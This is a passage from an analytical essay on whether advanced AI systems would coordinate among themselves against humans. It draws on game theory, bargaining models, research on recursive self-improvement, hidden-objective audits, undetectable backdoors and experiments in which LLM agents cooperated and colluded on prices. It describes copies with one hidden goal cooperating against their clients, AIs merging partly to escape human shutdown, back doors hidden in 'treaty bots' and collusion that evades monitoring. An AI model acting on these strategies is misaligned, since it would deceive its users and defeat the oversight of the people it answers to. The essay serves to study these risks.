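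These are good reasons to doubt that every country would follow the same path, but weaker reasons to expect humans to keep their place. As Jedlička acknowledges, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues add that countries which gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind those that did not, and that AI surveillance could stop a revolt before it grew. Strikes also put little pressure on an employer who no longer needs the strikers. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, when the studios still needed them to write scripts.

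## How many independent AI agents there would be

Hanson, Guive and Grace all rely on AI systems having peers, so their arguments fail if one agent is stronger than all the others combined. Even without such an agent, Grace expects that a few dominant AIs could conspire much more easily than millions could.

Suppose each agent that hears of a plot has a 1% chance of reporting it. The plot would stay secret 98% of the time if the plotter needed two partners, but less than 0.01% of the time if it needed 999. This assumes the agents decide independently. If the 999 were copies that always made the same choice, the plot would stay secret 99% of the time, the same as with a single partner.

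Counting developers, models, running copies or independent agents gives different numbers. Suppose five developers each offer two models and run 100,000 copies of each. That makes ten models and a million running copies. The number of independent agents, meaning sets of copies that work towards the same goal, could be anywhere from one to a million.

The number of running copies of AI systems may grow very quickly. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American AI company will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AIs. This growth would not necessarily increase the number of independent agents.

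### Whether copies of one model are one party

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* counts a group of copies as one AI if it "does not seriously compete with itself as it grows". By that test, copies of the same model could be separate AIs if each wanted to own as much as possible, because they would be rivals even though their goals would be described identically. They would have no reason to compete if they all wanted the world to contain more paperclips.

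Today, one copy of a model may draft a buyer's offer while another drafts the seller's reply. If each copy faithfully serves its client, the two are on opposite sides. But if training has given both the same hidden goal, and that goal is about the world rather than the copy itself, they could cooperate against both clients. A million copies could therefore be many independent parties if they did what their users wanted, but only one if they were all misaligned in the same way.

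This is a serious problem for the precedent argument, because copies with the same goal have little reason to fear being robbed by each other. A court could register each copy as a separate owner, but that would not give the copies separate interests in protecting property.

Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that, among emulated human minds (the "ems" of Hanson's forecasts), competition would favour copies that act as one. He called a group of related ems a superorganism if each member was ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims.

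Such a group could save an em in its most alert state, make a copy for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on short tasks. An em that cared mainly about itself would try to escape deletion, but a member of a superorganism would accept it. Regular deletion would also keep the copies' goals from drifting apart, since every replacement would start from the same saved state. If cheap copying had already pushed wages down to the cost of running an em, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid other ems for computers.

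Superorganisms might also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. Ems that cared about their own survival would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies, so it might consider the attack worthwhile.

In a talk at the Oxford Martin School, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

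Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that successful species and organisations often enforce shared values within a body or a team, but much less across a nation. Copies that did different jobs would learn different things, which might be hard to merge into one mind. A group that kept returning to a single saved em would lose much of this knowledge. He also thought that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits more cheaply. For example, an em could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when it no longer earned enough to cover its costs. Hanson accepted that workers in one trade might all be copies of the same em and cooperate somewhat better, but he saw no reason to expect the same across a whole civilisation.

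Some of Hanson's objections are weaker for current AI models than for ems. Developers routinely start copies from the same saved model, and they can train one model on the results of many copies' work. But he is right that shared values do not guarantee good coordination, since copies with the same aims can still have different information and get in each other's way. Developers could test how well copies coordinate, and on what, instead of inferring it from their shared origin.

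### How evenly capability is spread today

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

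These figures count models, so a developer that overtook its own model would add to the 17 changes without any rival catching up. The gaps between developers are better evidence. In data Epoch AI published in May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored about 159, 157, 156 and 155. The margins of error were more than ten points wide, so the order of the four is uncertain.

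In the same data, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. People with enough chips can retrain open-weight models for their own purposes, which could produce many more independent agents than there are developers.

Capability is much less evenly spread between countries. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every model that has led the index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four. If the United States government took control of the country's leading AI companies, it could turn several independent developers into one without any technical breakthrough.

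Test scores are also an incomplete measure of power. An agent would need enough chips, electricity, factories and money to defeat the rest of the world combined, and the index measures none of these. The index is good evidence that no developer has a large technical lead in released models, but weaker evidence about unreleased ones.

### AI that speeds up its own development

The main threat to this balance is AI that makes AI research faster. Guive discusses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much useful work an AI can do with a given number of chips.

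Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling their efficiency doubles the research they do each month. Let $E$ be cumulative research effort. Efficiency is then proportional to $E^r$, and so is the speed at which $E$ grows. The time needed to double $E$ is proportional to

$$\int_E^{2E}\frac{dx}{x^r}\propto E^{1-r}.$$

Each doubling of effort therefore takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. At $r=1$, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. At $r=2$, each takes half as long, so if the first takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three. At $r=0.5$, each takes about 1.4 times as long, and progress slows. So growth accelerates only while $r$ is above 1.

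Guive calls the available estimates of $r$ extremely noisy. He thinks the estimate for the chess program Stockfish is the most reliable, because researchers could count the changes made to its code over time. It is also the lowest. Estimates for soybean yields are below 1, while those for semiconductors range from 2.5 to 5. He concludes that there is about a 50% chance that $r$ for AI has been above 1 in recent years.

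Guive's estimate for a software intelligence explosion is much lower, at 5–10%, because past progress relied on growing supplies of chips and data. During an explosion, developers would not have time to add many chips, and AIs would have to generate their own data. That could work for chess but not for geography, which requires information from the outside world. These are good reasons to lower the estimate from 50%, but Guive does not calculate by how much, so the 5–10% figure is largely a matter of judgement.

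Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a condition that also covers research done partly by humans. Let $k$ be the number of points a model gains on Epoch's index when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Let $u$ be the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point. AI progress then accelerates without any growth in chips or human researchers if

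$$r\,u\,k>1.$$

If AIs did all the research and their effort doubled whenever efficiency did, $uk$ would equal 1, and the condition would again be $r>1$.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, which makes $r$ about 1. They put $k$ at 6.5, so acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra index point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive during a period in which Anthropic's models gained 16 points, which is about 9% a point and below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the benefit of each extra point is increasing.

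The conclusion depends heavily on $r$. One estimate in the paper has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, which the 9% figure would exceed. However, recent growth in the computing power that AI researchers use would lower $r$. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, two of the paper's co-authors describe the calibration as a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

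AI companies have more direct evidence, although most of it concerns their own products. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might make it easier for humans to lose control.

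The median OpenAI researcher's spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August, according to a chart described by Willison (2026). This is strong evidence of heavy use, but not of how much faster research became. Epoch AI measured output instead, and found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software added code that required very high effort on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier.

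Fast progress can also come from more chips or more researchers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from AI improving AI with how quickly further progress becomes harder. In its model, AI development can start to amplify itself before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be rapid without amplifying itself. Recent jumps in test scores are therefore not enough to determine whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

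An acceleration could run out in several ways. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI that improves algorithms to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples but may leave the rest. The supply of chips for experiments could also limit progress. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. AIs might also become much better at improving code without improving as much at other work, in which case even the leading system would need others to build power stations and run factories.

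If progress did accelerate, several developers could still accelerate together. Suppose the power of each developer's AIs doubles every $D$ months, and one developer is $L$ months ahead of $n$ equal rivals. Its AIs are stronger than all the rivals' AIs combined if

$$2^{L/D}>n.$$

A developer with a four-month lead over each of four rivals would become more powerful than all of them combined once power doubled faster than every two months. If power doubled only once a year, the same lead would make the developer 26% stronger than each rival. Acceleration could turn today's small gaps into a local takeoff, even if no developer's lead grew longer. Rivals could prevent this by catching up faster, perhaps by copying the leader's methods.

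### Whether separate AIs would merge

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that a non-local takeoff could also end with the AIs agreeing to build a joint successor or fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition.

Shulman describes a way to get a similar result without fusing minds. Superorganisms that sign a treaty could form joint inspection teams, with copies from every member, to search each member's territory for breaches. They could restrict the teams to short, public messages and regularly reset the inspectors to a saved state so that they could not bring secrets back to their own superorganisms. On a larger scale, these arrangements could produce what he calls a singleton, a single power able to enforce its decisions worldwide.

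He thinks they would have a strong reason to do this. In a fiercely competitive market, a superorganism might have to make risky changes to its own minds, even to its values, because falling behind could leave it unable to pay for its computers. A joint authority could forbid such changes.

AIs with different prospects might struggle to agree on the terms of a merger. One that expected to be far ahead next year would not accept a share based on its strength today, while one that expected a rival to overtake it would want to settle quickly. Frequent changes of leader could make a merger easier if they left every AI unsure of its future position. The AIs would also need a way to verify that the merged system would honour the deal.

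If AIs merged into one agent, humans would lose the protection described in the precedent argument, just as they would in a local takeoff. Even an AI that planned to merge in a few years would have less reason to protect human property in the meantime, unless its partners would refuse to merge with an AI known to have stolen property.

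## Whether AI systems could make agreements that humans cannot join

AIs that wanted to merge, or to divide human property among themselves, would first have to agree on terms and trust each other to keep them. People often fail to do this even when all of them would gain. If AIs could do it reliably with each other but not with humans, they would have a practical reason to make agreements without humans.

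### Why rational parties fail to agree

In Salib and Goldstein's example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, both sides could do better by agreeing to divide the resources peacefully. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational enemies sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

Suppose A would win a war against B with probability $p$, and the war would destroy a fraction $d$ of everything at stake. Fighting is then worth $p(1-d)$ to A and $(1-p)(1-d)$ to B. Both prefer peace if A's share $x$ satisfies

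$$p(1-d)<x<1-(1-p)(1-d).$$

The distance between the two ends is $d$. So if the two sides agree about $p$, some deal is always possible, and the range of possible deals is wider when war would be more destructive.

They may not agree about $p$. If A puts its own chance of winning at $p_A$ and B puts A's chance at $p_B$, a settlement exists only if

$$p_A-p_B<\frac{d}{1-d}.$$

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the two sides can still settle as long as their estimates of one side's chance of winning differ by less than 25 percentage points.

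Two sides that disagree about their relative strength could try to settle the disagreement by comparing what they know. Fearon argues that this often fails because a weak side can get better terms by pretending to be strong, so the other side has little reason to believe claims of strength. Proving such a claim might mean giving away military secrets. One history he cites suggests that Russian leaders looked down on Japan's army before the war of 1904–5 partly because Japan had concealed its strength.

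Commitment problems can prevent a deal even when both sides have full information. Suppose two AIs want the same power station, and A would win a fight for it nine times in ten. They could avoid the fight by rolling a ten-sided die and giving the station to A on nine of the numbers. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway. B would then keep the station only 1% of the time, compared with 10% if it fought at once, so it would refuse to roll. Powell (2006) argues more generally that disputes over things nobody can divide are really commitment problems.

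AIs would therefore need better ways than humans have to reveal what they know, to bind themselves, or both.

### Agreements between programs

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way for players in a game to bind themselves without a court. In what he called a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move on the player's behalf.

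In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who cheat get 1 each. A player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and cheats otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program will cheat, and the player who switched will get at most 1. Neither player therefore gains by switching, even though they play only once.

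This arrangement is fragile because one extra space in the text ends the cooperation. Two AIs from different developers would never match. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) solved this problem with FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two versions of FairBot would cooperate even if they were written in completely different ways.

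That seems circular, since each program is waiting for proof about the other. Let $C$ be the statement that both cooperate, and $\Box C$ the statement that $C$ has a proof. If $C$ has a proof, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both will cooperate. This reasoning is itself a proof that

$$\Box C\rightarrow C.$$

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that whenever one can prove $\Box C\rightarrow C$, one can also prove $C$. So there is a proof that both programs cooperate, and both find it and cooperate. This version assumes unlimited time to search for proofs, but Andrew Critch later proved a similar result for programs with limited computing power.

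PrudentBot, another program in the 2014 paper, is more worrying for humans. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would cheat a program that always cheats. Two PrudentBots cooperate with each other, but a PrudentBot cheats anyone who cooperates unconditionally. An AI that behaved this way would cheat humans who kept their promises whatever it did. To do better, humans would have to make their cooperation depend on what the AI was going to do, but Yudkowsky claims in his point 34 that they could not work this out from its code.

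If AIs could prove how they would behave, humans might be able to join their agreements, at least where both sides could state the terms exactly. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so an AI that wanted a deal with humans could give them its proof, and they could check it with simple software they wrote themselves. Humans could bind their own side by putting money under the control of a short program that the AI could read.

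Humans would be at a much greater disadvantage if AIs relied on informal prediction, a possibility Yudkowsky has also described. Each AI would simulate a range of AIs it might be facing, and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to cooperate in return. Humans could not run such simulations in their heads, and a proof checker would not help them.

### Whether AIs could read each other

Today's most capable AIs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Guive points out that these networks are opaque even to themselves, and more like brains than like formally verifiable software. He is not sure that AIs would gain anything by sharing weights that humans could not gain by scanning each other's brains. Paulson (2023), in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, makes the same comparison with MRI scans, and thinks AIs would need much better interpretability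 (methods for working out what happens inside a network) before they could rely on reading each other.

The comparison with brains is too pessimistic in one respect, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy the model and watch the copy respond to a thousand staged situations, which nobody can do with a person. Caspar Oesterheld showed in 2019 that programs can cooperate by simulating each other instead of proving things about each other's code. With some small probability, his program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act toward it and does the same. The small probability stops the two programs from simulating each other forever.

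If an AI shared its weights, the recipient could search them for weaknesses or run copies without permission, so the AI would have the same reason for secrecy as a country with a hidden army. It would also have to show that these weights, and no others, were making its decisions. If the shared copy could tell that it was being tested, its behaviour would be poor evidence of what the original would do.

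Some research suggests that inspectors can discover a model's goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the goal. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. This is encouraging for AIs that would allow inspection, but the researchers had planted one particular goal in a model much weaker than the AIs in this debate. An AI that expected an inspection and understood its own workings might be much harder to investigate.

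Advanced AIs might also redesign themselves to be easier to verify. Competition would favour those that did, because they could make deals that others could not. Over a long enough period, this is a strong reply to the objection about opaque networks, since nothing requires AIs to keep their present design. In the short run, becoming readable might require an AI to give up some capability, and an AI that could not read itself could not be sure that the new version would keep its goals. Designs that are easy for AIs to verify might also be easy for humans to verify, so the reply supports excluding humans only if they could not read the new designs even with good tools.

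### Mergers and jointly built enforcers

AIs could try to avoid the need for trust by merging into one agent. In *trade or merge?* (2008), the programmer Wei Dai compared this with the choice facing two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they must haggle and enforce contracts, and they will miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble with staff who pursue their own interests. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies.

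In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), he later supposed that AIs could merge by combining their utility functions, the formal rules by which an agent ranks outcomes. He concluded that merged AIs would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that Hanson's plan to preserve a shared law would therefore probably be futile.

Dai also concludes that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change how it works seemingly could not merge with one that refuses human control, because humans might then switch off or alter the merged AI. The AIs that humans could most easily correct would therefore be outside the strongest coalitions, and developers who insisted on keeping control would fall behind those who didn't.

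The conclusion about law depends on how far AIs merge. If they merged into a dozen blocs, the blocs would still have disputes with each other and might still want courts.

Combining goals is also harder than it sounds. Suppose one AI wants as many red paperclips as possible and another wants as many blue ones. They build a joint successor that gives equal weight to both:

$$U=\tfrac{1}{2}R+\tfrac{1}{2}B.$$

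If a kilogram of steel makes 1,000 red paperclips or 1,100 blue ones, the successor will make only blue ones. The AI that wanted red paperclips gets nothing, so it would have done better to keep its own steel. The two AIs could give each colour a fixed share of the steel, but that amounts to a property agreement that a machine enforces. They would still have to bargain over the shares, and each would gain by exaggerating its strength.

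Paulson objects that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine, so they might find merging no easier than humans would. They could perhaps train a successor on both sides' judgements about which outcomes are better, but they would then have to check what it had learned, which again raises the problem of interpreting a neural network.

An agreement might not need a full merger. Guive discusses "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. He says one party could hide a back door in the bot while helping to build it, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to design or inspect it properly.

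Cryptography gives some support to the worry about back doors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a back door in it that nobody could feasibly discover by testing its outputs. For some simple kinds of network, the paper showed that even an inspector with the weights could not find it.

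Those results concern a model that one party trains. Two AIs could make tampering harder by each repeating every step of the training on its own computers and comparing the results. They could also transfer their resources gradually, 1% at a time, so that a party that openly stopped transferring would gain about 1%. Gradual transfers would not protect against a back door that its maker planned to use after the last transfer.

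A weak AI that could not inspect the treaty bot would have much the same problem as humans, and might prefer ordinary courts.

### Sending an AI to represent humans

Humans could try to join through an AI that negotiated for them and inspected the other side's code, but they would need to know that it was on their side, which is the alignment problem again. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about plans that rely on several AIs to restrain each other. He argues that if humans understood AIs well enough to join their agreements, they could negotiate with a single AI, or build one that they knew would cooperate, and would not need rival AIs.

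A representative may not have to be perfectly aligned, though. People hire lawyers whose minds they can't read, and rely on professional rules and the lawyers' need for future clients. People could also hire several AIs from different developers to check the same agreement. These safeguards would be much less reassuring if the AIs could gain more from the other side than from any number of human clients.

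Dai's argument about merging also implies that if humans could change their representative's mind after it had signed an agreement, other AIs would have little reason to trust its promises. Humans could solve this by giving the representative final authority over one agreement, but any mistake it made would then bind them.

### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion

Plans to have AIs watch each other assume that the AIs will not secretly cooperate against their users. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that people can arrange this. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), compares conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

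| Easier to collude | Harder to collude |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| The plot works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins the plot |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Any system can contact any other | Only a few restricted channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe |
| All of them know these conditions hold | Systems lack knowledge of their situation |

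Developers often have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions on the right. A user who wants a good plan might ask several different systems to propose one and several others to find faults, and a single honest critic could expose a deceptive proposal. A fixed model that is reused for each problem, with no memory of previous ones, gives more consistent results and has less opportunity to build up a conspiracy.

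Yudkowsky answered with his example of 20 superintelligences and called it hubris to think humans could stop them from cooperating. He said the AIs might find a strategy nobody had thought to block. He accepted that humans could probably stop some weaker AIs from cooperating, but asked how humans would then use those AIs to prevent stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. He also thought it dangerous to train AIs to catch each other's deceptions, because such AIs would have to think about other minds and how to deceive them. He would rather build one AI that thought only about a narrow engineering problem.

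Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one arrangement that fails to do so does not refute him. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he also suggests having some AIs search for ways to seize power or cause destruction while rival AIs search for ways to stop them. Humans could then build defences before an attacker appeared. They might not be able to build enough of them, though, and Yudkowsky's six months would give them very little time.

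Drexler's argument applies less well to a whole economy of AIs. His main example is a set of systems that answer questions for human users. AIs that traded with each other would need to communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and see whether their partners had delivered. Those conditions are on the left of the table, and they also let selfish agents keep their contracts in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Humans could impose Drexler's conditions on the AIs that advise them, but imposing them on AI companies would prevent much of those companies' trade.

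### Whether misaligned AIs would fight each other

Some people expect misaligned AIs to be too hostile to each other to form a lasting coalition. An AI that wants to fill the universe with metal paperclips loses just as badly to a rival that wants plastic ones as it does to humans. Even a new version of the same AI could be an enemy if its developer had slightly changed its goals. The old version might then attack before it was replaced, even with little chance of success, and the attempt would warn humans. If one AI came close to winning, the others would have a reason to help humans stop it.

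But opposed goals alone are not enough to cause a war. The two sides in Fearon's model want the same resources from the start, and they can still usually find a division that both prefer to fighting. One thing that can prevent a deal is a large advantage to whoever attacks first. Suppose striking first raises either side's chance of winning by $f$. A peaceful division must then give each side at least what it could expect from a surprise attack, which is possible only if

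$$(1+2f)(1-d)\leq 1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad f\leq\frac{d}{2(1-d)}.$$

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, peace is possible as long as striking first adds no more than 12.5 percentage points to an even chance of winning. If war would destroy only a twentieth, the limit is about 2.6 points. AIs that could seize each other's computers by hacking, with little physical damage, might therefore find peace difficult. They could reduce the danger by keeping backups that no surprise attack could reach.

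A war among AIs would not necessarily help humans. The AIs could fight over land and power stations that humans need, and the winner might be stronger than before.

### Why humans and AIs might fail to make peace

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses Fearon's model to argue that AIs and humans would find it unusually hard to reach a settlement. As in his work with Salib, he considers moderately powerful AIs whose goals conflict with human goals.

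These AIs could act together without merging. Goldstein imagines them starting with strikes at companies that use AI workers, then pooling money for research that benefits all of them. Later they might make decisions by online vote, pay for an AI police force and eventually collect taxes. Every step has a human precedent, and none requires an AI to read another's code. The AIs would also end up with their own institutions, which could settle disputes among them without admitting humans.

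Humans and AIs might disagree widely about who would win a war, because they would have no earlier wars between them to learn from, and scores on multiple-choice tests are weak evidence of military strength. Goldstein expects many humans to assume that AIs will always be obedient, and so to treat their own victory as certain. If war would destroy a fifth of what was at stake, these humans could reach a settlement only with AIs that put their own chance of winning below 25%.

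AIs would also keep growing stronger. Suppose humans and AIs will share an income of 100 a year for two years. A war this year would destroy a fifth of the income in both years and give the winner the rest. Humans have a 70% chance of winning, so they expect 112 from fighting now. To keep the peace, AIs could offer humans the whole 100 this year. But if humans will have only a 10% chance of winning next year, they could expect 8 from a war then, and AIs would have no reason to give them more. Peace would be worth at most 108 to humans, so they would do better to attack now. If their chance fell only to 20%, peace could be worth 116, which is more than they expect from fighting now.

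This supports Goldstein's proposal to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because they leave little time to adjust a bargain. AIs would have the same problem with each other if their relative strength changed quickly, so a fast non-local takeoff could also make their own agreements unstable.

Some bargains between humans and AIs would themselves shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken AIs in every later negotiation, while allowing AIs to improve themselves would weaken humans. A compromise between these terms would still shift power toward one side, and neither side could easily promise not to use the power it gained.

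If war began, humans and AIs might be unable to limit it. Human enemies sometimes stop at a river, spare civilians or avoid poison gas, because each side expects the other to respect the same limit. Goldstein argues that these shared limits, called focal points, usually require some similarity between the two sides. AIs might have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return, and their data centres might be inside human cities.

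Goldstein suggests creating the missing similarities on purpose, for example by separating civilian AIs from military ones, or by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. A border could help contain a war, but it would also create a clearly separate society of AIs, which Guive thinks would make expropriation more likely. Goldstein's other proposals would work against this separation. He suggests giving AIs political and legal rights within existing countries, so that they identify with those countries, and building them to think very differently from one another, so that uniting is harder.

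## How current AI systems behave towards each other and towards humans

Most of the arguments so far concern AIs far more capable than today's. But researchers can already watch AI agents play strategic games, set prices for competing firms and work in large groups. These observations are limited evidence about how later systems would behave, because developers may train them quite differently. Researchers can still use the observations to test some steps in the arguments, such as whether selfish AIs cooperate without contracts, and what happens to outsiders when they do.

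### Whether AI agents cooperate with each other

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games in which each player is tempted to act selfishly, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and the weaker GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They played in every possible combination and made more than 50,000 decisions. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

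One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. In another, three players each had one unit, which they could keep or put into a common pot. The pot grew by half, and all three players split it equally. If all three contributed, each ended up with 1.5 units, but a player that kept its unit while the others contributed got 2.

The newer models almost always acted selfishly when they played a game only once and could not make a deal. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, kept its unit about 80% of the time in the shared-resource game but cooperated about half the time in the other games.

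Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that give selfish players a reason to cooperate. In the table, 0% is what the players would earn if everyone acted selfishly, and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. The last column gives the result of a simulation in which users kept switching to the models that earned the most.

| Arrangement | Average score | After users switch |
|---|---:|---:|
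| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, whose past moves are visible | 32% | not tested |
| The same, with the records of past partners too | 23% | not tested |
| A mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The mediator was a program that played for any agent that delegated its decision, following a plan every agent could read. Under a contract, agents paid each other amounts that depended on their actions. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the plans and contracts.

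These arrangements resemble Guive's treaty bots and the contracts in Salib and Goldstein's model, but the researchers' software enforced them perfectly and at no cost. The experiment therefore cannot settle Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 disagreement about how much selfish agents would have to spend on enforcement.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players could sustain full cooperation under each arrangement, but that it could also be stable for everyone to act selfishly. The outcome therefore depended on how well the models used the arrangement. In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Changing this to 70% or 90% in the prisoner's dilemma made little difference. Theory would also predict little difference, because all three probabilities are above the 50% threshold that the earlier formula for repeated games gives for these payoffs.

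The poor results with new partners matter for the precedent argument, which depends on AIs judging each other by how they treat third parties. When a new partner had acted selfishly towards another player in the previous round, the models acted selfishly towards it 80–100% of the time. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so an agent gained little from a good reputation. The records covered only how players treated other players, so they don't show whether a model would distrust an agent that had robbed a human outside the game.

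Punishment also mattered in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), a preliminary study of a game in which diners split a restaurant bill and each is tempted to order something expensive. Selfish agents took over the population by the second round of imitation when there was no punishment, but cooperation replaced the other strategies when punishment was heavy enough. However, the researchers assigned each agent its strategy, so the study is better evidence of which strategies spread than of what the models would choose for themselves.

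Language models can also play games in which each player submits a program that the others can read. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested models in pairs and in evolving populations. The models wrote cooperative programs, deceptive ones, and ones that simply maximised their own payoff. Some models therefore tried to deceive each other even though they could read each other's programs. These programs are much easier to inspect than the models themselves.

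Small changes in wording can affect the results of this kind of experiment. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should check for such effects before drawing general conclusions. One of its case studies keeps a ten-round prisoner's dilemma the same and changes only how the prompt describes the agent, explains the game and presents earlier rounds. In *CoopEval*, the broad patterns across thousands of decisions are more reliable than the results for any particular set of opponents, because each combination played only three times.

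The results fit Hanson's view that selfish agents can cooperate well if they have suitable institutions. They also suggest that coordination is not trivial for current models, which did badly without such institutions and had mixed results with them. But everyone affected by these games was a player who could act in them, whereas the difficult case for Hanson is a human who has something worth taking and no way to retaliate.

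### Cooperation at the expense of customers

Competing firms can cooperate by keeping prices high, and their customers, who are outside the arrangement, pay more. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could learn to do this without instructions, but they needed long training to do so, and language models don't.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated a market in which two firms each let an AI agent set their price for 300 periods. After each period, each agent saw both firms' prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit. They did not suggest cooperating with the other firm or say that a computer was setting the other firm's prices. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

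The original agents, which used GPT-4, consistently charged more than competing firms should. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment 21 times with GPT-5.2. Each unit cost the firms 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain in a single period by changing its price alone, was 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. Over the last 50 periods, the agents charged 1.79 on average. Profit averaged 27.2 per firm, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.8 under a monopoly.

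The GPT-4 agents behaved much like players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If one cut its price, the other tended to cut its own for several periods, by less each time. In their written plans, the agents also warned against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected the agents' behavior, Fish and colleagues went back to early points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more.

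Agents charged less when their instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. When an agent with this reminder competed against one without it, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the reminder charged less and earned more. So the agents could keep prices high without a strict agreement, even when one took advantage of the other.

Telling the agents that profit now is better than profit later had almost no effect. The average price was 1.685 with this instruction and 1.689 without it. In theory, impatient players should find cooperation harder. But the agents weren't told how much less a later profit was worth, so the instruction may not have made them impatient enough to matter.

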